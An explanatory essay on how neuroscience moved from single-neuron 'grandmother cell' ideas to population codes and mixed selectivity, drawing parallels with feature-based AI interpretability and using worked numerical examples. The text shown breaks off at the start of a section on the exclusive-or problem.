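# From single neurons to populations and features: how neuroscience and AI interpretability revised the same idea

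## What does it mean for a neuron to stand for something?

In neuroscience, neural coding is the study of how the activity of nerve cells carries information about the world. Interpretability is a younger, similar field that studies how artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, arrive at their outputs. Early researchers in both fields often watched one neuron at a time, noted what made it active, and concluded that the neuron stood for that thing. Many of their successors think this is at best partly right, for reasons that depend on what a recording can and cannot show.

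### Recording from brains and from networks

A neuron in a brain sends its signals as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Spikes all look much alike, but their number and timing vary. Experimenters record them with an electrode, a fine wire whose tip sits close to the cell. They usually summarize the spikes as a firing rate, the number per second, and average it over several showings of the same stimulus because a cell rarely responds exactly the same way twice. For decades, an electrode recorded from only one cell or a few. Newer probes record from hundreds or thousands at once, which is still a small share of the cells in most brain areas.

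An artificial neuron, or unit, is a line of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation: one number per unit per input. (A language model takes in text piece by piece, so there it is one number per unit per piece.)

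Because the network is a program, researchers can record all of these numbers. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies artificial networks, lists the advantages he has over neuroscientists. He and his colleagues can store every unit's responses to millions of images, without noise, and return later to exactly the same units. They also know every weight, whereas a wiring map of a brain, according to *Visualizing Weights*, shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, or whether one excites or inhibits the other. And they can set any unit to zero, or to any other value, run the same input again and see how the output changes. Neuroscientists can silence or drive cells with electric current or light, but they can't reach any chosen cell so easily. There are also fewer artificial neurons to study. Olah puts the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million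 neurons, and the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, at about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a team to study each.

### Tuning

The textbook case of a neuron that stands for something comes from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording there in anaesthetised cats. The cortical cells hardly responded to small light and dark spots, which work well on cells in the retina. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that a cell suddenly began to fire very fast as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their apparatus. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it fired only when that line lay within a narrow range of angles.

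Hubel and Wiesel (1959) gave the systematic account in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. They closely studied 45 cells in 24 cats, recording from each cell for two to nine hours. For most cells they found a restricted area of the retina where light changed the cell's firing. They called this area the cell's receptive field, a term already used in work on the retina. They then moved a small spot of light around the field to map where it raised the firing and where it lowered it. In the cortical cells these two regions lay side by side, often as a long strip with an opposing region on each side, whereas in retinal cells they form a disc and a surrounding ring.

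This layout explains why a cell prefers a particular angle. One cell had an upright strip where light excited it and flanks where light inhibited it. An upright slit of light fell along the strip and missed the flanks, so the cell fired strongly. The same slit laid horizontally covered a small part of the strip and larger parts of the flanks, so the effects cancelled and the cell did not respond. It did not respond to a large spot over the whole field either.

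If one plots such a cell's firing rate against the angle of the line, the result is a tuning curve, roughly bell-shaped, with its peak at the preferred angle. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define it as the average response for each value of the stimulus:

f(θ) = E[r | θ]

where r is the response and θ the angle. If the curve is flat, the cell's average rate does not depend on the angle. The tuning of many V1 cells is far from flat. For a typical cell of one common type in the monkey, Hubel reported, an experimenter with a slide projector could find the best angle to within 5 or 10 degrees.

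A clear peak in a cell's tuning curve does not show that the cell stands for the angle at the peak. Suppose a cell fires 50 spikes a second for a vertical line and 30 for a line tilted 20 degrees either way. Nobody could tell from a rate of 30 alone which way the line leans. The line could also be vertical but faint, because contrast changes the height of V1 tuning curves but not the preferred angle, according to Pohl, Walker and colleagues in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*.

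The peak is also the wrong place to look for fine distinctions. A standard measure of how well a response separates neighbouring stimuli is the Fisher information. For a cell whose spike counts scatter in the simplest random way (a Poisson process), Kriegeskorte and Wei give it as

J(θ) = f′(θ)² / f(θ)

that is, the squared slope of the tuning curve divided by its height. At the top of the bell the slope is zero, so J is zero as well. The cell is most useful for telling apart two nearly equal angles on the sides of its curve, away from the angle it supposedly stands for.

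An experimenter can only find the best stimulus among those presented, as Földiák (2002) noted about work on higher visual areas in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*. Hubel and Wiesel mostly used slits and edges, and they warned that their sample was small and that their electrodes might have missed some kinds of cell. Later studies with natural images found preferences that slits and edges do not reveal. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) reports V1 neurons that respond best to curves, rings, corners or textures, as well as others that respond best to bars. Models built on the classical cell types often fail to predict responses to natural images, as *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* notes. Firing also depends on things other than the stimulus, such as whether the animal is running, which affects nearly half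 of V1 cells in mice, according to *Illusory Essences*. These findings do not disprove orientation tuning, but they make "this cell stands for a vertical edge" a much stronger claim than "this cell fires more for vertical edges than for the other things we showed it".

Pohl and colleagues give the example of a neural response that seems to track ripeness in an experiment where every ripe apple was red. The response may be tracking colour instead, and only ripe green apples would distinguish the two possibilities. They also separate several things a neuroscientist might mean by saying that a response represents a feature, a property of the input such as ripeness. The response may be sensitive to the feature, so that one can infer the feature from it. It may be specific, so that little else changes it, and it may be invariant, so that other features make no difference once this one is fixed.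 It may also be functional, which means that the rest of the brain uses it. A tuning curve is evidence mainly about the first two. Showing that the brain uses a response requires other evidence, ideally from interfering with the cells. In one classic experiment they cite, stimulating neurons tuned to a particular direction of motion biased an animal's reports towards that direction.

Researchers can record an artificial network completely, but they still face these difficulties because they have to choose the inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists as its first principle for interpretability that measurement choices constrain every inference. Artificial networks, too, can contain information they don't use, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns against assuming that a network relies on information just because researchers can extract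 it from activations. In artificial networks, however, researchers can easily check by altering the activation and observing the effect.

### A population as a single point

The responses of several neurons together are less ambiguous than the response of one. We can plot the firing rate of neuron A on the horizontal axis of a graph and that of neuron B on the vertical axis. If A fires at 10 spikes a second and B at 50 when an animal sees a cup, the response is a point near the top left. A key might give 50 and 10, a point near the bottom right, and a shoe 40 and 40, a point above and to the right of the middle. This graph is an activation space. It has one axis per neuron, and each point in it is the joint response of all the neurons. With three neurons the space is three-dimensional, and with a thousand it is impossible to picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

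Suppose that some later neuron should fire for the shoe and for neither of the others. Neuron A alone cannot drive it through a simple threshold: its rates are 10, 50 and 40, with the shoe in between. Neuron B has the same trouble. But the sum of the two rates is 60 for the cup, 60 for the key and 80 for the shoe, so a unit that fires whenever the sum passes 70 picks out the shoe. This is a linear readout, a downstream unit that takes a weighted sum of activities and compares it with a threshold:

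fire if w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ > threshold

Here both weights are 1. They define a direction in the space, the diagonal running up and to the right, and the sum measures how far each point lies along it. Weights of 1 and −1 give a different direction, on which the cup scores −40, the key 40 and the shoe 0. The same two neurons therefore support both distinctions, but only the second shows up in the tuning of A or B alone.

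Researchers often deliberately use only linear readouts. Pohl and colleagues explain that a very flexible decoder might extract information that no part of the brain could access, whereas a single downstream neuron or layer could plausibly compute a weighted sum. Interpretability researchers call the same tool a linear probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as essentially equivalent to an established method of analysing patterns in brain scans.

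The information a readout can extract depends on how the points lie relative to one another, and Kriegeskorte and Wei stress that differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same arrangement. For example, rotating the three points clockwise by 45 degrees, and adding a constant so that no rate falls below zero, leaves the distances between them unchanged. A readout with suitably adjusted weights and threshold works as well as before. Before the rotation, an experimenter recording from neuron A would have found that it responds most to keys and nearly as much to shoes. After it, the shoe lies furthest along the horizontal axis, and the same experimenter would report a shoe neuron.

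### Local, sparse and dense codes

The shoe neuron and the key-and-shoe neuron belong to different kinds of code. In *Sparse coding*, Földiák and Endres (2008) order codes by the share of neurons active for any one item. A local code, at one end, gives each item its own neuron or small group of neurons that represent nothing else. The hypothetical grandmother cell, a neuron for one's grandmother and nobody else, would belong to such a code. A dense code, at the other end, has about half the neurons active for any item, and only the whole pattern identifies it. A sparse code lies in between. Each item activates a small group of neurons, and these groups can overlap. Földiák compares a local code to a computer keyboard, which has a key for each letter. The string of ones and zeros that the computer stores for each letter is a dense code.

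A local code needs eight neurons to represent eight objects, one for each. Three neurons that can each be on (1) or off (0) can also represent all eight, because together they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns.

| Object | Eight dedicated neurons | Three on/off neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 10000000 | 000 |
| Key | 01000000 | 001 |
| Shoe | 00100000 | 010 |
| Lamp | 00010000 | 011 |
| Book | 00001000 | 100 |
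| Ball | 00000100 | 101 |
| Fork | 00000010 | 110 |
| Coin | 00000001 | 111 |

The dense code has a much larger capacity than the local code. The local code needs a ninth neuron to represent a ninth object, while each neuron added to the dense code doubles the number of patterns, so eight neurons could code 256 objects. In general, N on/off neurons can represent N items with a local code and 2ᴺ with a dense one. A sparse code is enough to get most of the practical benefit. If exactly five of 100 neurons are on for each item, there are about 75 million possible patterns, compared with 100 for the local code.

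If a neuron dies, the local code loses one object and keeps the other seven, but the three-neuron code can no longer identify any object reliably. If its last neuron goes silent, the key (001) produces the same pattern as the cup (000), and the lamp becomes indistinguishable from the shoe, the ball from the book and the coin from the fork. Distributed codes are usually thought to withstand damage well, but Foldiak and Endres attribute that robustness to redundancy, and a code that uses every one of its patterns has none. Adding a fourth neuron that is on whenever an odd number of the other three are on would fix this, because anyone who knew which neuron had died could work out its state from the rest.

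Two objects at once are harder to represent in the dense code. Suppose that a neuron is on if either object would turn it on. In the local code, a key and a shoe turn on two neurons, which identify both objects. In the three-neuron code, 001 and 010 combine into 011, which is the pattern for the lamp. Földiák calls such falsely indicated objects "ghost" items. Here, each of the 28 possible pairs produces the pattern for a single object.

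A sparser compromise would use five neurons, with two on for each object, which allows ten patterns. Two objects together switch on three or four neurons, so they can't be mistaken for a single object, although it may be unclear which two they are. If one neuron is lost, all ten objects can still be told apart, as long as we know which neuron is gone. Activity in a cortex is usually much sparser than two neurons in five, but even this code avoids the worst problems of both extremes.

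The patterns in the table are arbitrary, but Földiák thinks what the parts of a code stand for matters more than how sparse the code is. If the first neuron were on for everything made of metal, an unfamiliar metal object would share part of its pattern with the key and the coin, so an animal could apply what it had learned about them to the new object. In a purely local code, the patterns for different objects don't overlap.

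Neuroscientists have moved from asking what each neuron stands for to studying whole populations, in which many neurons respond to mixtures of things. Interpretability researchers have moved from reading single units to looking for features as directions in activation space. A network may represent more features than it has neurons, which they call superposition. Both groups changed their basic unit of explanation, which is a larger step than withdrawing a mistaken result. It is debatable whether such a change strengthens a field or counts against it.

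## Did neuroscientists believe in grandmother cells, and what replaced them?

Few neuroscientists claimed that the brain has a single neuron for each familiar person or object. In the serious proposals of the 1960s and 1970s, several or many neurons represented each person or object, and researchers disagreed mainly about how exclusively those neurons responded to it. Population codes gradually replaced these proposals. In such a code, the joint activity of many neurons carries the information, and the activity of any one neuron can be quite uninformative.

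### A joke and a serious proposal

Jerry Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), coined the term "grandmother cell" in a story he told his students. An imaginary neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, even if she is upside down, stuffed or drawn as a caricature. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes his own mother cooked, but he no longer remembers her. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, reprints the story from a letter by Lettvin. The article's abstract dates the story to 1967 and the main text to about 1969, which is more likely because Roth's novel came out in 1969.

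Even in Lettvin's joke, thousands of cells represent one mother. Gross also allows for many grandmother cells with the same responses, so losing one or two would do no harm. The common objection that a person would forget her grandmother if one particular neuron died applies only to a stricter version of the idea than Lettvin's.

Lettvin did not know that Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had already seriously proposed something very similar. In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), Konorski predicted "gnostic" neurons, from the Greek for knowledge, which would respond to complex things such as faces, hands and places. He expected neurons for the same kind of thing to be grouped in "gnostic fields". Gross traces the prediction to three lines of work. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells at successive stages of the visual system become more selective about shape and less sensitive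 to position, and Konorski assumed that this trend continued at later stages. Other researchers had found that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe, had trouble telling things apart by sight. Konorski also knew of patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after brain damage.

Between 1969 and 1972, Gross and his colleagues reported finding some of the neurons Konorski had predicted, cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively for hands or faces. Konorski took them as confirmation, and brain imaging has since revealed specialised regions much like his gnostic fields. But even the most selective face cells usually respond to several faces, though more weakly to some, and different cells are sensitive to different aspects of a face. Gross suggests that a group of such cells, rather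 than a single cell, may represent a particular grandmother. He also reports little good evidence of similar cells for fruit or branches, though these also matter to monkeys. His explanation is that monkeys need to tell individual faces apart more than individual bananas, and that faces are unusually alike.

Hubel and Wiesel doubted that the trend ended in a cell for one particular item, but they admitted that they had "no good alternative to offer" (quoted in Barwich, 2019, *The Value of Failure in Science*). Barwich thinks the lack of a credible alternative helped keep the term "grandmother cell" in use.

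### Barlow's few active neurons

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the British vision scientist Horace Barlow had proposed a compromise between two older ideas. In 1890 the psychologist William James speculated about a "pontifical" cell, which all the other cells influence and to which consciousness is attached. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected that idea in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. According to Gross, Barlow thought that one cell could not represent all aspects of a percept (a thing as someone perceives it), and that a small number of cells must do so together. He called them cardinal cells, because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them.

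Barlow set out his view in five "dogmas", which he described as speculative. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces them. In paraphrase:

1. To understand the nervous system, study how individual cells interact, rather than anything larger or smaller.
2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each sensory neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that sets it off, to patterns that recur in the input.
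4. A percept corresponds to activity in a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons. Each of these stands for something about as complex as what a word describes.
5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

The comparison with words in the fourth dogma shows that Barlow was proposing a sparse code, in which a few neurons together represent a percept, rather than a local code with one neuron per percept. A sentence about a grandmother takes several words, most of which also occur in sentences about other people. Similarly, a few active neurons might together represent an old woman in a red hat, and some of them would also be active for a young man in a red hat.

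Barlow did keep the single neuron as the unit of explanation. A longer version of his first dogma states that describing each cell's activity and its responses to other cells is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. David Marr, who developed a computational theory of vision, objected that this leaves out what the system is computing. He also complained, in a passage that Barwich quotes, that the great discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s were not followed by equally dramatic ones in the 1970s. This was unfair to the work on face cells, although other laboratories did not begin to replicate that work until about ten years after the first reports.

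The fifth dogma also has a drawback. Barlow interprets a lower firing rate in a V1 cell as less certainty that the cell's preferred line is present, but comparing several differently tuned cells can show whether the line is tilted or faint.

### Precision from broadly tuned neurons

Neurons that each respond to a wide range of things can together support fine distinctions, as long as their ranges overlap but aren't identical. This is called coarse coding. In Gross's example, one neuron might respond to wrinkles, another to white hair and a third to several different old women, but only one grandmother produces the whole pattern.

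The best-known demonstration is *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction* (Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner, 1986), a study of neurons in the arm area of the monkey's motor cortex, which helps to control voluntary movement. Each neuron fired fastest when the monkey reached in that neuron's preferred direction, and more slowly the further the reach was from it. Each neuron responded to a very broad range of directions, yet a monkey can direct its arm precisely.

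Researchers commonly describe such a neuron with a cosine curve, as MacLean and Hatsopoulos explain in a chapter on population codes:

r = b + k cos(θ − φ)

Here r is the firing rate, θ the direction of the reach and φ the neuron's preferred direction. The baseline rate is b, and k is how far the rate rises above baseline at its peak. Suppose four neurons, A to D, prefer right, up, left and down, and each has a baseline of 30 spikes a second and a k of 20. If the monkey reaches to the right, 30 degrees above the horizontal, A fires at 30 + 20 cos 30°, or 47.3 spikes a second. A reach 30 degrees below the horizontal would give the same rate, and a reach straight to the right would give only slightly more, 50, so A's rate alone is a poor guide to the direction of the reach.

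To combine the four, draw an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction, as long as the change in its rate from baseline. If the rate has fallen, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is the population vector, P:

P = (r₁ − b₁)c₁ + (r₂ − b₂)c₂ + … + (rₙ − bₙ)cₙ

where each c is an arrow of length 1 in that neuron's preferred direction.

| Neuron | Preferred direction | Rate | Change from baseline | Arrow |
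|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 47.3 | +17.3 | 17.3 to the right |
| B | Up | 40.0 | +10.0 | 10.0 upwards |
| C | Left | 12.7 | −17.3 | 17.3 to the right |
| D | Down | 20.0 | −10.0 | 10.0 upwards |

The arrows add up to 34.6 to the right and 20 upwards. The angle whose tangent is 20/34.6 is 30 degrees, the direction of the reach. The two neurons that slowed down contributed as much as the two that sped up.

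Georgopoulos and colleagues did the same sum in three dimensions with real neurons, and the population vector matched the direction in which the monkey moved its arm. They used 475 cells in a later analysis. The simple sum depends on preferred directions being spread evenly. With a second neuron identical to A, the rightward total in the example would rise to 52 and the vector would point at 21 degrees instead of 30. Halving the weight of each of the two identical neurons would correct the error. The population vector is a set of weighted sums, one for each axis of movement, so it uses the same arithmetic as a linear readout without the threshold. The result shows that an experimenter can work out the direction from the population, but it doesn't show whether any part of the nervous system performs this particular sum.

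### Noise that averages away and noise that does not

The example left out noise. A real neuron's firing rate varies even between identical reaches, and using many neurons helps because independent errors tend to cancel. If the errors in the neurons' rates are independent and each has variance σ², the error in the average of N neurons has variance σ²/N. So if the typical error (the standard deviation) of one neuron is 10 spikes a second, the typical error of the average of 100 neurons is 1 spike a second.

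Errors in the brain are not independent, however. Each neuron's noise is correlated with the noise in thousands of others, according to Medical Xpress (2015) in a report on work by the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow. If every pair of neurons has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average becomes

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks but the first doesn't, because the shared part of the noise pushes all the neurons the same way and averaging cannot remove it. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 neurons has a typical error of 3.3 spikes a second instead of 1. An unlimited number of neurons would only reduce it to 3.2, which is no better than 10 independent neurons.

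Some shared noise is harmless. If all four neurons in the reaching example fire 6 spikes a second faster than usual, the extra arrows cancel in opposite pairs and the vector still points at 30 degrees. But if a fluctuation lowers A and raises C by 2 spikes a second, and raises B and lowers D by 2.9, the four rates become those of a reach at 40 degrees, and no readout of these neurons could detect the error. Adding neurons would help only if the new ones did not share the fluctuation.

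### The "Jennifer Aniston" recordings

Recordings from the human brain revived the argument about grandmother cells in 2005. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and chose the sites on medical grounds alone. The recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and plays a large part in memory.

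In a first session, a patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had triggered a response. In a later session, they showed three to eight versions of each of these, among other pictures. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. A neuron counted as responding only if its firing exceeded its average baseline by more than five standard deviations and included at least two spikes.

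They recorded from 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were clusters of neighbouring neurons whose spikes they did not separate. About 13 per cent of the units (132) responded to at least one picture. On average, these 132 responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Fifty-one of them responded to different pictures of the same thing: 38 to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a kind of food.

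One neuron in the hippocampus fired about five spikes at each of seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It was nearly silent for the 80 other pictures the patient saw, including some of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. To measure this selectivity, the researchers calculated how well a threshold on the spike count would separate the seven photographs from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neuron scored 1.00, and the median for the 51 units that qualified was 0.94. To qualify, a unit had to score higher than it did with 99 random groupings of the pictures.

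Another patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of other people as Catwoman. A photograph and a string of letters share no visual feature that could explain this. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person and the person's name. A cluster in a third patient responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. The response apparently depended on which building the patient thought it was. Barwich describes a later experiment in which patients saw a picture that was part Bill Clinton and part George Bush. The neurons' responses matched the president the patient reported seeing.

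Neurons like these are now called concept cells. They seem to have more to do with memory than with sight. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) contrasts concept cells with neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where graded responses and tuning curves are everywhere. Rey and colleagues think a full memory combines the two, with neurons in the medial temporal lobe mostly representing who or what something is, whatever form it appears in, and those in the neocortex supplying the sensory detail.

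### Sparse, but not one neuron per person

Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly denied that they had found neurons that each code for only one thing. They noted that some units responded to more than one person or object, that half-hour sessions could cover only a tiny share of possible stimuli, and that finding a picture a cell responded to in so little time suggested that each cell responded to several.

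The first reason is weaker than it looks, because only two of the eight units that responded to two things were single neurons. The other six were clusters, in which each neuron may have responded to only one thing. *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, Quian Quiroga's supplement to the paper, describes, for example, a wire that picked up both a neuron that responded to Aniston and one that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Without careful sorting of the spikes, the two would have looked like a single unit. But the supplement also describes a single neuron that responded both to the Opera House and Baha'i Temple and to pictures of Aniston with Pitt. The Aniston neuron responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

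The third reason can be made exact. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated a neuron's sparseness, a, which they define as the share of all the things a person knows that the neuron responds to. For a strict grandmother cell, a is 1 divided by the number of known things. For a fully distributed code it is one half. If a neuron responds to s of n pictures, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, the probability of each value is now proportional to

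aˢ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ˢ

For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1 per cent. If the neuron responds to none of the 100, values up to about 3 per cent are still plausible. One neuron therefore gives a poor estimate of *a*, so Waydo and colleagues pooled data from 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent, with a best estimate of 0.54 per cent under the strict definition of a response.

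That is very sparse, but the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so at 0.54 per cent a typical picture would still activate some five million of them. An adult may recognise 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. If each neuron responded to only one thing in 10,000, we would expect 0.37 responsive units (42 × 88 / 10,000) in an average session with 42 units and 88 pictures, but Waydo and colleagues found 7.9.

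Their model assumes that all the neurons are equally sparse and respond independently. It predicts about 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as they found, although its prediction of 17.9 effective pictures is close to the actual 16.4. Some of the silent units may have served a different function, and leaving out half of them raised the estimate from 0.54 to 0.9 per cent.

Other biases, however, would make the estimate too high. Many neurons near an electrode never fire during a session, so researchers don't count them, and the patients saw people and places they knew well, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their figure as an upper bound and accept that some neurons may respond more sparsely. They also consider that the cells might track which things are recent or familiar to the patient. In that case a neuron might respond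 to only one or a few of hundreds of such things, though a typical picture would still activate millions of neurons.

### Bowers's defence of dedicated neurons

Zimmer (2009), writing in the magazine *Discover*, said that most scientists considered grandmother cells fictional. He reported that Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, thought researchers had given up on the idea too soon. Bowers had argued that year that neuroscientific findings are compatible with localist models, in which each familiar word, face or object has a dedicated unit.

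His argument depends on a distinction between what a neuron responds to and what it codes for. In a well-known model of reading from 1981, every word has its own unit. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue", because the words share three letters. The "blue" unit still codes only for "blue". By the same reasoning, a neuron that fires strongly for one face and weakly for another might still be dedicated to the first.

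Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, adds that the theory has only ever concerned familiar things, so the brain's lack of a neuron for a face it has never encountered is no objection to it. Bowers, Martin and Gale make a similar complaint about the evidence in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, and argue that the real issue is how the brain identifies familiar stimuli.

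David Plaut and James McClelland, who had helped develop the reading model, wrote one of the main replies, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010). They point out that nobody can show that a neuron codes for only one thing without testing it on everything. In one study that Bowers cited, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It might have been responding to some detail that was rare among those 27, and it might have responded to other faces too. This argument undermines the evidence for dedicated neurons but doesn't show that there are none.

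They also corrected Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 things in Waydo's estimate might all be views of the same person. The estimate is of distinct things. If each neuron responded to only one thing, and that thing made up at least 0.2 per cent of everything someone knows, they could know at most 500 things.

Plaut and McClelland also argue that recordings of activity cannot settle where knowledge lies, which is what they take Bowers to be making a claim about. Activity can be spread over many neurons even when the knowledge behind it is local. In the reading model, for example, deleting the unit for "time" stops the model from treating "time" as a word, because only that unit's connections held the knowledge. Akakhievitch's operation would be a better test than recording, if a surgeon could find all the mother cells and remove nothing else.

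Their deepest objection concerns what counts as one thing. A grandmother is a fairly clear case, but most objects people recognise are new to them, such as this morning's slice of toast. A dedicated neuron for toast in general would ignore differences that sometimes matter, such as whether the slice is buttered. If the brain instead kept a neuron for every slice it had seen and recognised a new one by the combined activity of those neurons, it would be using a distributed code. In distributed codes, similar things have overlapping patterns of activity, and the differences between the patterns can preserve the finer distinctions.

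Some researchers still defend grandmother cells. In *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Roy (2013) argues that they are widespread, and reports that Barlow himself had come to think that they exist and that researchers can record them reliably. But Roy's definition includes cells for whole categories, such as animals or cars. Barwich objects that proponents preserve the idea by redefining it to fit each new finding. In a commentary on her article, Roy (2020) rejects her conclusion that the idea has failed. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since both sides accept that concept cells exist.

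### From single neurons to populations

Barwich observes that neuroscientists mostly forgot about grandmother cells rather than disproving them. That understates the evidence against the strictest version, with one neuron per person. If only one neuron in a billion had stood for Jennifer Aniston, the researchers would have had almost no chance of finding it. The looser version, with many neurons that all respond to the same thing and nothing else, has lost support without a decisive test. The pooled recordings count against it as a general rule, but they can't exclude it for every neuron. Konorski's idea of specialised regions has survived. So has Barlow's idea that each percept activates a small share of a large number of neurons, at least in the medial temporal lobe. Barlow's first dogma has lost the most support, because many neuroscientists now think that describing neurons one by one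 doesn't fully explain what they do together.

Advances in recording technology contributed a lot to this change. Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded the neurons in their population one after another. Such data can show how each neuron's average firing rate depends on the direction of a reach, but not how the neurons vary together during a single reach. Recording many neurons at the same time reveals this shared noise. Barwich links the wider change in how neuroscientists think about object recognition to the growing ability to record from populations.

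The anatomy of the cortex is another reason to expect population codes. MacLean and Hatsopoulos note that most connections between cortical neurons are weak, so a neuron has to combine many inputs before it fires. They add that coding takes more than one neuron, but that nobody yet knows how many make up a coding population or how far across the brain it extends.

Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham named the new view in *Towards the Neural Population Doctrine* (2019), describing populations as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden followed with *The Population Doctrine in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2021). They thought the population doctrine was coming to rival the single-neuron doctrine but had not replaced it, and noted that it had so far most influenced the study of movement. The doctrine's basic tool is the activation space, in which a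 thought or a movement is a path and the directions that matter need not align with any single neuron. The doctrine can therefore accommodate neurons with no simple preference, such as the prefrontal neurons that Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed in 2013, many of which respond to combinations of task variables.

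## What is mixed selectivity, and what does it buy?

The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, helps an animal follow rules and keep things in mind. Many of its neurons are hard to label. One might respond to a certain picture, but only during a particular task, or only if another picture came first. Its activity depends on several task variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Some kinds of mixing let a simple downstream neuron make distinctions it could not make otherwise, even though the mixing looks like disorder to anyone who expects each neuron to stand for one thing.

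### Pure, linear and nonlinear

Mice tend to eat a food that they have smelled on another mouse's breath. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses this habit to explain the different kinds of neuron. Suppose a mouse smells banana or strawberry on a companion's breath, and then finds one of the two fruits. Let x be 1 if the fruit is a strawberry and 0 if it is a banana, and let y be 1 if the breath smelled of strawberry and 0 if it smelled of banana. A neuron's firing rate r could depend on x and y in three ways.

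Pure selectivity: r = b + w₁x

Linear mixed selectivity: r = b + w₁x + w₂y

Nonlinear mixed selectivity: r = b + w₁x + w₂y + w₃xy

Here b is the rate for two bananas, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed numbers. A pure neuron could instead depend on y alone. In a nonlinear neuron w₃ is not zero, so the effect of the fruit depends on the smell. Either or both of w₁ and w₂ may be zero.

| Fruit | Smell | Pure neuron | Linear mixed neuron | Nonlinear mixed neuron |
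|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strawberry | Banana | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Banana | Strawberry | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Strawberry | Strawberry | 30 | 40 | 60 |

In the linear neuron, a strawberry adds 20 spikes a second whatever the smell. In the nonlinear neuron, a strawberry adds 20 after a banana smell and 40 after a strawberry smell. The difference between the two is the interaction, w₃, which is 20 for the nonlinear neuron and zero for the others. Real recordings are noisy, so experimenters usually use a statistical test, analysis of variance, to check whether the interaction is larger than chance would produce.

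Whether a neuron is labeled pure or mixed depends on the variables the experimenter chose. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is a linear mixed neuron if the variables are the two forms of praise, and a pure neuron if the variable is the total amount of praise. Similarly, a neuron that fires whenever the fruit matches the smell is a nonlinear mixed neuron if the variables are the fruit and the smell, and a pure neuron if the variable is whether they match.

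### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose a downstream neuron receives input from two pure neurons, one with activity x and one with activity y. It is a linear readout, so it fires if

w₁x + w₂y > t

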